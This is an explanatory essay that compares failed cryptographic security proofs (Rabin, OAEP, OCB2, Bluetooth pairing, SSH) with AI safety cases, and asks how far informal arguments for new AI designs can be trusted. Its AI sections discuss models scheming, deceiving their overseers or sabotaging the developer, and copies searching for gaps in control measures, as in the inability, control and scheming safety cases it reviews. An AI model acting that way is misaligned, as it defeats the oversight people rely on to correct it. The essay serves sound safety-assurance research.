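# How far to trust informal safety arguments for new AI designs

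## What a safety argument claims and what a security proof proves

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from stated premises to the claim that a system will not cause a given harm. Engineers have long written such arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft, and the companies that build the most capable AI models now write them too. When a system has run for decades, the argument can use its operating record as evidence. A new AI design, as the term is used here, is one without enough operating experience to show by itself whether it is safe. Its developer has to decide whether to build or release it before learning how it behaves in use, so the decision rests on reasoning, usually a mixture of mathematics and prose.

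Cryptographers, who design codes that keep messages secret or authentic, have published mathematical proofs of security since the late 1970s, and other cryptographers have broken a number of the systems those proofs covered. This record gives some idea of where reasoning about an untried system tends to go wrong, although AI differs from cryptography in ways that limit the comparison.

### Why testing does not settle the matter

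Tests can replace an operating record only when the harm would occur fairly often. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives as a sample objective that an AI system should have less than a 10⁻⁷ chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. If such events arrive at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). To reject a rate of 10⁻⁷ per year with 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%, which takes T = ln 20 / λ, or about 30 million years without an event. Running many copies in parallel does not help much, since the objective covers the whole deployment and copies of one model share its flaws. Near misses and smaller accidents are informative, but inferring the risk of a rare disaster from them is again a step that somebody has to defend.

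Google DeepMind had the same difficulty in its safety report on the model Gemini 3 Pro, which called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data".

Safety arguments differ in how many of their steps are proved. Some are informal throughout, as when a developer argues that a model that failed every test of stealth could not sabotage the developer unnoticed. Others are partly formal, as when a developer proves that a monitor blocks every command on a list and then judges that the list contains every dangerous command. In a fully formal argument, every step is proved. For example, a developer might prove that a small neural network never outputs a steering angle above ten degrees for any sensor reading in a stated range.

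An argument is informal if its conclusion depends on even one step that rests on prose, analogy or judgement. The monitor argument is therefore informal, even though it includes a theorem. The steering proof is formal only if it concludes no more than its theorem proves. Inferring from it that the car is safe on the road adds an informal step, which is probably the weakest in the argument.

### Rabin's encryption with small numbers

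One of the earliest security proofs shows how a system can be broken even though the theorem about it is correct. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of the matching private key should be able to decrypt it. Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proposed a system whose public key n is the product of two large primes, p and q, which are the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from a large n takes impractically long with the methods Rabin knew.

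Rabin's function maps a message x to the remainder of x(x + b) after division by n, where n and b are both public. Completing the square reduces inverting this function to finding square roots, so it is enough to consider the case b = 0, in which the sender squares the message and keeps the remainder.

If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. To send the message 10, the sender squares it to get 100, divides by 77, and transmits the remainder, 23. The owner, who knows the primes, finds the square roots of 23 separately for each prime (3 and 4 for 7, 1 and 10 for 11). Combining them gives 10, 32, 45 and 67, whose squares all leave the remainder 23 when divided by 77. The owner then has to recognise which of the four is the message.

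Rabin proved that anyone who can find such roots without the primes can also find the primes. Suppose a decryption routine takes a number and returns one of its roots, by whatever method. To factor 77, you choose a number at random, say 10, square it, and give the routine 23, the remainder when 100 is divided by 77. You then take the difference between 10 and the routine's answer and compute the greatest common divisor of that difference and 77. This calculation is quick even for enormous numbers.

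| Root returned | Difference from 10 | Greatest common divisor with 77 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 77 | Nothing learned |
| 32 | 22 | 11 | Factor found |
| 45 | 35 | 7 | Factor found |
| 67 | 57 | 1 | Nothing learned |

The second row works because 32² and 10² leave the same remainder when divided by 77, so 77 divides their difference, which is (32 − 10)(32 + 10) = 22 × 42. Since 77 divides neither 22 nor 42, one of its primes must divide 22 and the other 42. The routine is given only the number 23, which fits all four roots equally well, so it cannot be biased toward the uninformative answers. Each attempt therefore succeeds with probability one half, and it takes two attempts on average.

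If the decryption routine needs F(n) steps, Rabin's method factors n in an expected 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps. Even a routine that works for only one message in a thousand yields the factors in about 2,000 F(n) steps, so if factoring is infeasible, decrypting even a thousandth of the messages is too. No such theorem existed for RSA, a public-key system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had published the year before. Breaking RSA was at most as hard as factoring and might have been easier.

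Cryptographers call this type of proof a security reduction. It shows that anyone who breaks the system could also solve a problem that cryptographers assume is hard.

Suppose the attacker can also get the owner to decrypt numbers of the attacker's choosing, for example through a server that decrypts whatever arrives and sends back the result. The attacker picks 10, squares it modulo 77 and submits the result, 23. The owner uses the private key to find the square roots of 23 and answers with one of them, 32. The attacker takes the difference between 32 and 10, which is 22, computes its greatest common divisor with 77, and obtains 11. The attacker can then read every message sent to that owner. The same attack breaks a key of several hundred digits after two requests on average.

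The owner takes the place of the decryption routine in the proof. The proof is still correct, and the attacker uses it as a set of instructions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, credits Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA, with pointing out this weakness soon after Rabin's report appeared, in its essay *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*.

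Rabin had anticipated a version of the attack on digital signatures. An owner signs a message by publishing a root of a number computed from it, so an attacker who can choose what the owner signs might collect useful roots. Rabin had the signer add a fresh random suffix of, say, 60 bits to the message and scramble the result with a hash function (a public procedure that compresses a text to a short number), so that the attacker could not control the number. His theorems do not cover this defence, which he supported with a paragraph or two of explanation, so the case for the signature scheme is only partly formal. He gave the encryption scheme no equivalent defence.

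In 1988 Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest published a signature scheme with a security proof that covers an attacker who can request signatures on messages of their choice and adapt each request to the earlier answers.

### The five parts of a security proof

In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Koblitz and Menezes (2019) review fifteen years of their own papers on security proofs that gave less assurance than they seemed to. They object to the phrase "provable security" and divide such a proof into four components, saying that it should ideally have a fifth, an interpretation. The division works for safety arguments in general because it separates mistakes that need different checks.

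| Part | In Rabin's encryption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| System description | Squaring modulo n, with p and q kept secret | The authors take for granted that incoming data have the right form, and an attacker sends data that do not |
| Definitions | The attacker knows n and wants to recover messages | Real attackers can do things that the definition leaves out |
| Assumptions | Factoring a large n is infeasible | The evidence for a premise is weak, or a component that the authors treat as ideal is not |
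| Proof | Roots lead to factors | A step contains an error, or the guarantee shrinks to nothing at the sizes in practical use |
| Interpretation | "Breaking this is as hard as factoring" | Readers take a conditional theorem for a promise about the deployed product |

Rabin's encryption scheme failed because the definition of security in his theorem in effect allowed attackers no decryption queries, and about two are enough to break the scheme. Cryptographers have since learned to state such definitions in numbers. In Koblitz and Menezes's example, an attacker with time t and q queries tries to tell which of two messages a sender has encrypted, and succeeds by guessing correctly with probability at least ½ + ε. Readers of a definition in this form can ask whether the number of queries it allows is realistic.

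Koblitz and Menezes see some value in proofs, though they are harsh about the field's claims. A proof rules out some kinds of attack, so testers can concentrate on the rest, and difficulty in constructing a proof can point to a real weakness. Rabin's theorem, for example, showed that an eavesdropper who only intercepts messages has no easier attack than factoring.

### Safety cases and the arguments inside them

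The nearest thing to a security proof in AI is the safety case, which Buhl and colleagues define as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It has a scope (the system and the conditions of use), objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments and evidence. Readers are supposed to presume the system unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise. Safety cases entered Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and later spread to other dangerous industries. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics blame them for a false sense of assurance.

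Two papers from 2024 brought the form to the most capable AI systems, the one by Buhl and colleagues and, some months earlier, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. The argument types now in common use come from Clymer and colleagues:

- **Inability.** The system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A red team, people whose job is to attack the system, works out how it could do harm and designs substitute tasks that any such plan would require. The system then fails these tasks even after extra training on them. The argument also needs the premise that the red team is about as inventive as the users and the AI itself, which Clymer and colleagues single out as difficult to justify.
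- **Control.** The system might be dangerous if left alone, but restrictions and monitoring contain it. The developer assumes that some users and some copies of the model look for the best way around the restrictions, and tries to show that they would not find one.
- **Trustworthiness.** The system could cause a catastrophe but behaves as intended. Here the trouble is that conditions after release may differ from those in testing, and that a rare input may set off behaviour that no test happened to sample.

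A fourth type, deference, would rely on trusted AI advisers to vouch for AI systems too complex for people to assess. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models grew stronger. They rated sixteen example arguments, including formal certification, on practicality, maximum strength and scalability to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

By 2026 the largest developers all published something of this kind, though only some used the name. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. The company's governance body must then find the remaining risk acceptable before external release. For a model below all of the framework's thresholds, the argument is that it "should not possess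 the capabilities" needed to cause serious harm. Google DeepMind concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes risk reports. A trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned autonomous actions by its models was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's first report under its current safety policy followed in February 2026. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, rejects the reasoning in that report's section on AI that automates research, but does not claim that the risk is high. METR finds that a survey Anthropic relied on, about how people used the model, provides little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size,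 its framing and the known difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. Since Anthropic changed the policy in April 2026, a trust that helps govern the company has been able to request external reviews of these reports.

OpenAI has already moved from arguing inability to arguing control in one area, cyber capability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model reaches the company's "Critical" level in this area, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI could no longer claim inability, so it based its case for release on stronger protections against harmful use.

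Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, think that AI developers use the term "safety case" but omit much of the method. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the case. AI developers mostly start their safety cases when the model is finished, and report that nobody could find anything wrong with it. This matters for a new design because the reasons behind the design are the only evidence available before the first training run.

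### Where the comparison with cryptography gives way

Cryptographers can say in a line or two what counts as a break. In AI safety, the definition of failure is vague or differs from one document to the next. Clymer and colleagues give billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths as examples of a catastrophe, while Buhl and colleagues give tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks vary in how they define risk tiers and thresholds. A model could therefore pass under one definition and fail under another with the same test results. MIRI, writing about hypothetical AI with human-friendly goals, expected such goals to be harder to specify than security, because specifying them involves a good deal of philosophy and specifying security does not.

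For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's in London and the nonprofit SaferAI spent about four person-months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause such harm the model would need both the stealth of a top human and an awareness of its own situation, and that it lacked at least one of these.

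The reviewers found that the case did not define "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory attached to it, or whether "internal deployment" covered all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. In Koblitz and Menezes's terms, the definitions and the system description were both incomplete. The reviewers were also unsure whether the case had informed the decision to release the model or was a research exercise.

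The reviewers also objected to Google DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. They called this an intuitive analogy and offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after a bad software release sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds it, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone, and one clear case is enough to put the assumption in doubt.

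AI safety also lacks cryptography's long record of attacks. Mathematicians have tried to factor large numbers for centuries, and their failures make the assumption behind Rabin's theorem credible. Premises about what an AI model needs in order to deceive its overseers are a few years old, and the models keep changing. The reviewers point out that awareness of its situation makes a model more useful, so developers are working to increase one of the abilities that the safety case depends on the model lacking. Experience is starting to accumulate, and some of it is unfavorable. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

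The lessons of cryptography probably apply best to control arguments, which, like cryptography, assume an opponent who searches for gaps. They apply less well to a claim that a new design has no harmful aims. If that claim is true, nothing inside the system is searching for gaps, so the argument has to justify the claim itself, which has no close equivalent in cryptography.

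## Security proofs that contained an error

Rabin's proof was correct, but his encryption scheme was vulnerable to a kind of attacker the theorem didn't cover. Cryptographers have also published proofs that were wrong, some of them for widely used systems. Koblitz and Menezes list ten that they consider major and cite flawed proofs for dozens of other protocols. Seven of the ten appeared at Crypto and Eurocrypt, two of the field's most prestigious conferences. In six of the ten, at least seven years passed before anyone published the error. The list can't include errors that nobody has found yet, so typical delays are probably longer. Researchers have also found flaws in the proofs for two newer standards, the signature schemes SPHINCS+ and Dilithium.

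A system can still be secure if its security proof contains an error. Cryptographers may be able to repair the proof or prove a weaker result. If not, they may still have a convincing informal argument. In the worst case, the theorem was false and someone can carry out a real attack. Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming the worst until someone shows otherwise.

### OAEP

*Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1994) proposed OAEP, a way of preparing a message before encrypting it with RSA or a similar function. OAEP was supposed to resist attackers who can get the key's owner to decrypt texts for them, as in the attack that breaks Rabin's scheme. Cryptographers now use a strict definition of security against such attackers. The attacker writes two messages, receives an encryption of one of them (the target), and has to tell which it is. Before and after seeing the target, the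 attacker may have any other encrypted text decrypted, and may choose each request based on the earlier answers.

OAEP works with a trapdoor permutation f, a function that anyone can compute but only the holder of a secret can reverse. In the formulas below, ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ, so combining with the same string twice changes nothing. G and H are hash functions. The sender

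1. appends a block of zeros to the message and picks a random string r;
2. computes s = (message and zeros) ⊕ G(r);
3. computes t = r ⊕ H(s);
4. sends f(s, t).

The owner reverses f, recovers r from s and t, removes G(r) from s, and rejects the result unless the zeros reappear. For the proof, Bellare and Rogaway treated G and H as ideal random functions, a common simplification.

Bellare and Rogaway first proved that OAEP is "plaintext aware", meaning that anyone who makes an encrypted text that the owner will accept must know the message inside it. The zeros will almost certainly fail to appear unless the text's maker has computed G and H on the right inputs, and anyone who has those inputs can work out the message. They then concluded that a decryption service is useless to an attacker, because it returns only messages that the attacker already knows. They wrote of this second step, "We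 omit proofs of this, but the intuition is quite clear." Earlier in the paper, they had warned that the intuition behind a simpler scheme masked some subtleties, and they gave a full proof for that scheme in an appendix.

The second step fails because the attacker holds a ciphertext that somebody else created. Bellare and Rogaway defined plaintext awareness for an attacker who starts with only the public key. An attacker who also has the target ciphertext may be able to alter it into another valid ciphertext without knowing what either contains. Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001), showed how this could happen.

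Suppose the message is 1011, followed by two zeros, and G(r) is 011010. Then s is 110110. The attacker flips the fourth bit of s, which gives 110010, and adjusts t so that r stays the same. The owner combines 110010 with the same G(r) and gets 101000. The two zeros at the end are intact, so the owner returns the message 1010. The attacker flips the fourth bit of this message to recover the secret, 1011.

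Here the sender computed G(r) while encrypting the target, and the attacker used the result without computing G(r). Bellare and Rogaway's proof tracked only the values of G and H that the attacker had asked for.

In 1998 Bellare, Rogaway and two coauthors published a stronger definition of plaintext awareness, which covers an attacker who has seen other people's encrypted texts, and gave a valid proof that it yields the protection wanted. They also stated that OAEP is plaintext aware, but the only proof of this, from 1994, used the older, weaker definition. That proof establishes only that OAEP resists an attacker who stops asking for decryptions once they receive the encrypted text they are trying to break. The gap went unnoticed for about seven years, during which OAEP became the industry-wide standard for RSA encryption.

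The attack requires reading s and changing t inside the encrypted target, which a good f might prevent. Shoup therefore constructed an f that allows both. It leaves s unencrypted and encrypts t with a smaller function that lets anyone flip bits of t without learning t. This f is still hard to reverse because t stays hidden, but OAEP built on it is insecure.

Nobody has shown that such a smaller function exists, but Shoup proved that one does in a hypothetical world where every algorithm can consult a certain extra function. The usual kind of security reduction only feeds inputs to the attacker and to f and reads their outputs, so it would hold in that world too. OAEP is insecure there, so no reduction of this kind can prove it secure for every trapdoor permutation. A proof that assumes more about f could still work.

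*RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues, 2001) proves that OAEP is secure when used with RSA. The proof makes a stronger assumption, that recovering even s alone from f(s, t) is infeasible. This is false for Shoup's f, but with RSA, recovering s is about as hard as breaking RSA. Anyone can multiply the number hidden inside an RSA encryption by a known factor. Someone who could recover s from both the original and the multiplied version would have a linear equation in two small unknowns, which standard methods can solve to reveal the whole hidden number.

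RSA-OAEP thus turned out to be secure, in Shoup's words, "essentially by accident, rather than by design". Its security depends on an algebraic property of RSA that the 1994 argument never used. Shoup also published a variant, OAEP+, which replaces the zeros with a hash of r and the message, and gave a complete proof for it. Fifteen years after OAEP was introduced, *Beyond Provable Security* presented a machine-checked proof of it and fixed minor glitches in the earlier proofs, including the corrected ones.

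### OCB2

The error in OCB2's security proof led to a practical attack. Rogaway, one of the inventors of OAEP, published OCB2 in 2004. It encrypts a message and attaches a tag that lets the receiver detect tampering. It uses a block cipher E, which encrypts blocks of fixed size under a shared key. The sender combines each block with a position-dependent mask before and after applying E, except for the last block, which is masked only before.

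Rogaway proved that this masked cipher is secure if its user follows two rules: never run the mask-before type in reverse, and never use both types at the same position. He also proved that OCB2 would be secure if built from an ideal version of the masked cipher. The two results can be combined only if OCB2 follows the rules. Minematsu, one of the people who broke OCB2, says in the 2018 slides *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption* that the 2004 paper covered this step only briefly, with a remark about formalizing an intuition.

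OCB2 breaks the second rule whenever a receiver checks a short message after a sender has encrypted a longer one with the same nonce (a number meant for one message only). For example, position 1 is an ordinary block in a two-block message but the last block in a one-block message.

An attacker can exploit this with a single encryption request. Let 2L and 4L be the secret masks at positions 1 and 2, and let len be the block that encodes the length of a full block. The attacker asks for the encryption of two blocks, len and any block M₂, and receives C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) and C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len). The attacker then submits the single block C₁ ⊕ len with the tag M₂ ⊕ C₂, which equals E(4L ⊕ len). The receiver XORs the block with E(2L ⊕ len) and obtains the message 2L ⊕ len. The correct tag for that message is E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len), which also equals E(4L ⊕ len) because 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L in OCB2's arithmetic.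 The tags match, so the receiver accepts the forged message.

The forgery succeeds every time, whatever block cipher the users choose. Rogaway's theorem had implied that, with a secure cipher and 128-bit blocks, an attacker would need about 2⁶⁴ blocks of data.

Inoue and Minematsu published the forgeries in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (2018), 14 years after the proof appeared and nine years after the international standards body ISO adopted OCB2. They had been rereading the proof for educational purposes and to look for improvements. They noticed a small flaw and tried several times to fix it, because they believed the design was sound. In their first report, they wrote that the attacks did not break privacy. Two weeks later Bertram Poettering announced an attack that did, and three days after that Tetsu Iwata announced how to recover entire messages. ISO moved to drop OCB2 from its standard.

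Masking the last block in the same way as the others is a small change that repairs OCB2. The attacks do not work on the earlier version, OCB1, or the later one, OCB3. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) noted that Rogaway had been recommending OCB3 for years, but still called the story "terrifying".

### Ordered multisignatures

Boldyreva, Gentry, O'Neill and Yum published a paper in 2007 that included a scheme for compressing signatures by different people on different messages into a single short signature. The scheme's security depended on the hardness of a new mathematical problem. To support that assumption, they gave a four-page proof in the generic group model, which means the problem was supposed to be hard for any attacker who can combine the elements of a mathematical group but cannot see how a computer represents them. In 2009 Hwang, Lee and Yung showed that solving a few equations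 breaks both the problem and the scheme.

Even after the break, experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, the computer scientist Lipton (2010) blamed the model, because a real attacker can exploit structure that generic groups hide. A commenter signing as "adam o", who wrote as a coauthor of the 2007 paper, replied that the attack works in generic groups too. The commenter said that the proof had been wrong and that the coauthors had since corrected the assumption, the scheme and the proof. Koblitz and Menezes also write that the hardness proof was wrong. A more realistic model would have fixed the problem Lipton first described, but finding the actual error required someone to check four pages of algebra.

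### Zcash

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that can hide the sender, recipient and amount of a payment. Since outsiders cannot add up the hidden amounts, each hidden payment carries a short cryptographic certificate showing that it creates no new money. The original certificates followed a 2014 design by Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza, who had modified an earlier system called Pinocchio. Their design had no full security proof and relied mainly on its similarity to Pinocchio, which had one.

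Because of an error in the modification, the one-time setup produced extra numbers that honest users never need. A cheat could use them to bypass a consistency check and turn a certificate for one statement into a valid-looking certificate for another. In Zcash, this made it possible to create money without anyone being able to tell.

Several experts had examined the design. Bryan Parno, one of Pinocchio's inventors, found a different error in it in 2015. In 2017 Bowe, Gabizon and Green, who all worked on Zcash, wrote a security proof and missed the flaw. Gabizon found it in March 2018. The company behind Zcash told very few people, replaced the certificates in a scheduled upgrade that October, and disclosed the flaw in February 2019. It reported no evidence of counterfeiting, but the system's privacy limits how much counterfeiting anyone could have detected. Zcash continued to operate with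 a different proof system.

### The sparse vector method

Some privacy theorems in machine learning have failed in the same way. A procedure is differentially private if changing one person's record alters the probability of any output by at most a fixed small factor. Researchers get this property by adding random noise, and each answer they release normally uses up part of a limited privacy budget. The sparse vector method uses less of that budget when an analyst asks a long series of questions of the form "is this count above the threshold?" and most of the counts are below it, because only the "above" answers use up the budget.

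The method loses less privacy because it adds noise to the threshold only once. Suppose one person's record can change each count by at most one. If all the answers are "below", raising the noisy threshold by one makes up for the change in every count at once, so a thousand such answers weaken the privacy guarantee no more than one does. For an "above" answer, the same shift goes in the wrong direction, so the method also needs noise on each count and a limit on the number of "above" answers.

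Lyu, Su and Li (2017), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, compared versions of the technique that other researchers had published between 2011 and 2015. Three were not differentially private at any level, and a fourth gave a much weaker guarantee than claimed. One of the three added no noise to the counts. Suppose one person in a dataset has trait B and nobody has trait A, while in a second dataset that person has A instead. An analyst asks whether the count for A, and then the count for B, is above a noisy threshold. For the first dataset, the answers are "below, above" whenever the threshold falls between zero and one. The second dataset can never produce those answers, because the threshold would have to be both above one and below zero. Anyone who sees "below, above" can therefore rule out the second dataset with certainty, which differential privacy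 is meant to prevent. Correct versions of the technique remain in use.

### What the errors have in common

The errors have three possible explanations: the researchers treated a step as routine, they used an earlier result outside its conditions, or too few people read the proof. The cases support some of these explanations more than others.

| Case | Years to discovery | Step treated as routine | Result used outside its conditions |
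|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 7 | Yes, proof omitted | Yes, awareness without a target |
| OCB2 | 14 | Yes, brief remark | Yes, the two masking rules |
| Multisignature paper | 2 | No, four-page proof | No sign of it |
| Zcash | 4 | Yes, similarity to Pinocchio | Yes, Pinocchio's proof |
| Sparse vector | About 2 to 6 | Unclear | Yes, free "below" answers |

Misuse of an earlier result best describes the error. Treating a step as routine is also common, and Koblitz and Menezes give another example. One paper on a fast method for checking many digital signatures at once stated that techniques its authors had used before would prove the method sound, adding "Details omitted due to page limits." Boyd and Pavlovski later broke the method.

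Some errors come from unstated assumptions. A proof for a method of checking RSA signatures in bulk assumed that all the messages were different, although the definition of security allowed repeats. With the common exponent 3, an attacker could add three copies of an unsigned message to the batch, adjust one genuine signature, and pass the check. Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, would have called this assumption a hidden lemma.

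The idea that too few people read these proofs is harder to support. Koblitz and Menezes make a good case that reviewing is weak, because conference deadlines are short and authors usually put proofs in appendices that reviewers are not expected to read. But the claim that OAEP left unproved was in the main text, where any reader could see that the proof was missing. Minematsu had coauthored a paper on the masked cipher in OCB2 years before he helped to break OCB2. Parno studied the Zcash design closely enough to find another mistake. These experts read parts of the arguments carefully, but in OAEP and OCB2 each part was correct by itself, and the mistake was in how the authors had joined the parts.

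Correct proofs also skip routine steps and borrow earlier results, so neither is strong evidence of an error. But a reviewer can, with little effort, list every borrowed result with its conditions and test each use against them. This would probably have exposed the OCB2 error in 2004, because Rogaway had written the two rules down. The check is harder to do on an informal argument. Google DeepMind's scheming case, for example, borrowed its assumption about people under ordinary oversight without stating any conditions, so the outside reviewers had no written rule to test it against.

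## Correct proofs about the wrong system or the wrong attacker

Rabin's encryption scheme has a correct security proof, but a kind of attacker that the proof leaves out can break it. This is a model mismatch, a difference between the system or attacker in a proof and the real one. Rereading the proof will not reveal the mismatch, because every step is valid, so someone has to compare the proof with the real system and its attackers.

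### Bluetooth pairing

When two Bluetooth devices first connect, they agree on a secret key in a process called pairing. An attacker between them could intercept their messages and substitute others. Bluetooth's designers wanted to limit such an attacker's chance of success to one in a million.

The devices begin by exchanging points on an elliptic curve, the set of pairs (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b, where all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. A formula adds any two points to give a third. Both devices start from the same public point P, and each picks a private number, u for the first and v for the second. The first sends uP, the sum of u copies of P, and the second sends vP. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own private number, so both get uvP, whose x-coordinate is the shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees only uP and vP has no practical way to compute the secret.

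The exchange does not verify either device's identity. In numeric comparison mode, each device therefore computes and displays a six-digit number based on the x-coordinates of both exchanged points and two random values. The owner confirms that the two numbers match. If an attacker had substituted points with different x-coordinates, the numbers would almost certainly differ.

In 2009 Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this mode. The proof treats the points as elements of an abstract group, which can be added together but have no coordinates. The six-digit number therefore depends on each whole point in the proof, but only on the x-coordinate in a real device.

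Nine years later, Biham and Neumann's *Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* turned this difference into an attack. The attacker sets the y-coordinate of both points to zero in transit and leaves x unchanged, so the displays still match. The altered points are on curves with a different b from Bluetooth's, but the addition formulas never use b, so the devices calculate as usual.

To add a point to itself, you draw the tangent at that point and see where it meets the curve again. If the point's y-coordinate is zero, the tangent is vertical and doesn't meet the curve again, so the sum is the group's zero element. If Q is the altered point, 2Q is therefore zero and 3Q is Q. Multiplying Q by an even private number gives zero, and multiplying it by an odd one gives Q. Each device picks its private number at random, so each number is even with probability one half, and both are even with probability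 one quarter.

| First device's number | Second device's number | First device computes | Second device computes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Zero | Zero | Attacker knows the secret |
| Even | Odd | Zero | First altered point | Pairing fails |
| Odd | Even | Second altered point | Zero | Pairing fails |
| Odd | Odd | Second altered point | First altered point | Pairing fails |

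An attacker who keeps intercepting messages can raise the success rate from 25% to 50%. Near the end of pairing, the first device sends a check value computed from its secret, and the attacker can use it to tell whether that secret is zero. If it is not, the attacker guesses which of two values the second device holds and forges a matching check value. When the guess is right, which happens half the time, the attacker relays and re-encrypts everything the devices send each other.

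A device would have rejected the altered points if it had checked that incoming points satisfied the curve equation. The Bluetooth standard listed this check as one of three optional precautions, and most manufacturers chose instead to change their private keys regularly, which gives no protection against this attack. Biham and Neumann found chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel vulnerable, along with Android's Bluetooth software.

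Fischlin and Sanina point out in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite* that Lindell's proof also assumed fresh private numbers for every pairing, while the Bluetooth standard lets devices reuse them. Because the proof identifies a session by its exchanged points, they conclude that, strictly speaking, it cannot guarantee even basic correctness for real Bluetooth.

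Most of the proofs also cover only one pairing mode at a time. In the "method confusion" attack of 2021, the attacker pairs with one device by numeric comparison and with the other in a mode where the owner types a six-digit code. The owner types the number shown by the first device into the second, which approves both connections to the attacker. Because of such attacks, Fischlin and Sanina proved only a weaker theorem, which guarantees the security of later connections only if no attacker interfered with the first. *Formal Analysis of BLE Secure Connection Pairing* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports another confusion attack on the low-energy version of Bluetooth.

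### SSH

System administrators use SSH to log in to remote computers. In 2002 Bellare, Kohno and Namprempre found theoretical weaknesses in its encryption and proved that any of several small changes would remove them. A draft internet standard that Bellare co-wrote described the modified protocol as provably private even against attackers who submit altered messages and watch how the receiver reacts.

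*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, 2009) showed how to read parts of encrypted SSH traffic, and the technique also worked on one of the variants with a proof. SSH sends data in packets. The first four bytes of each packet give its length, and SSH encrypts them to hide where packets begin and end. The receiver can't check the anti-tampering tag at the end of a packet until the whole packet has arrived, and it has to decrypt the length to know when that is. It therefore acts on the length before authenticating it.

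The attacker copies an encrypted block from earlier traffic, perhaps one containing part of a password, and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts the block and reads its first four bytes as the packet's length. The attacker then sends random blocks, one at a time, until the server reports a bad tag. The amount of data sent by then reveals that length. In the encryption mode that SSH then used most, the plaintext of a block is its raw decryption XORed with the encrypted block before it. The attacker has seen the preceding block in both the earlier traffic and the new, and can easily convert the length back into four bytes of the original message.

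A four-byte length can be as large as 2³², so on average the attacker would have to send about 2³¹ bytes, or 2²⁷ blocks of 16 bytes. OpenSSH, the most common implementation, rejected lengths above 2¹⁸ and lengths that did not fit a whole number of blocks. A random length passes these checks with probabilities of about 2⁻¹⁴ and 2⁻⁴, so the attack succeeds about once in 2¹⁸ (262,000) attempts. Each failure closes the connection, so the realistic targets are secrets that a program sends again every time it reconnects, such as a stored password.

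The 2002 model left all of this out. In it, encrypted messages arrive whole, and the attacker cannot tell one kind of decryption failure from another. *A Surfeit of SSH Cipher Suites* (Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues) reports that every model of this kind of encryption up to that time had left out delivery in fragments. Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, added the missing behaviour and proved another of SSH's encryption modes secure in the improved model.

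OpenSSH's developers had meanwhile patched the software, but in 2016 Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues bypassed the patch by measuring how long the server took to compute the tag. They also proved several newer modes secure, using a corrected and extended model. *Terrapin Attack* (2023) pointed out that those proofs depended on a false assumption about SSH's packet numbers.

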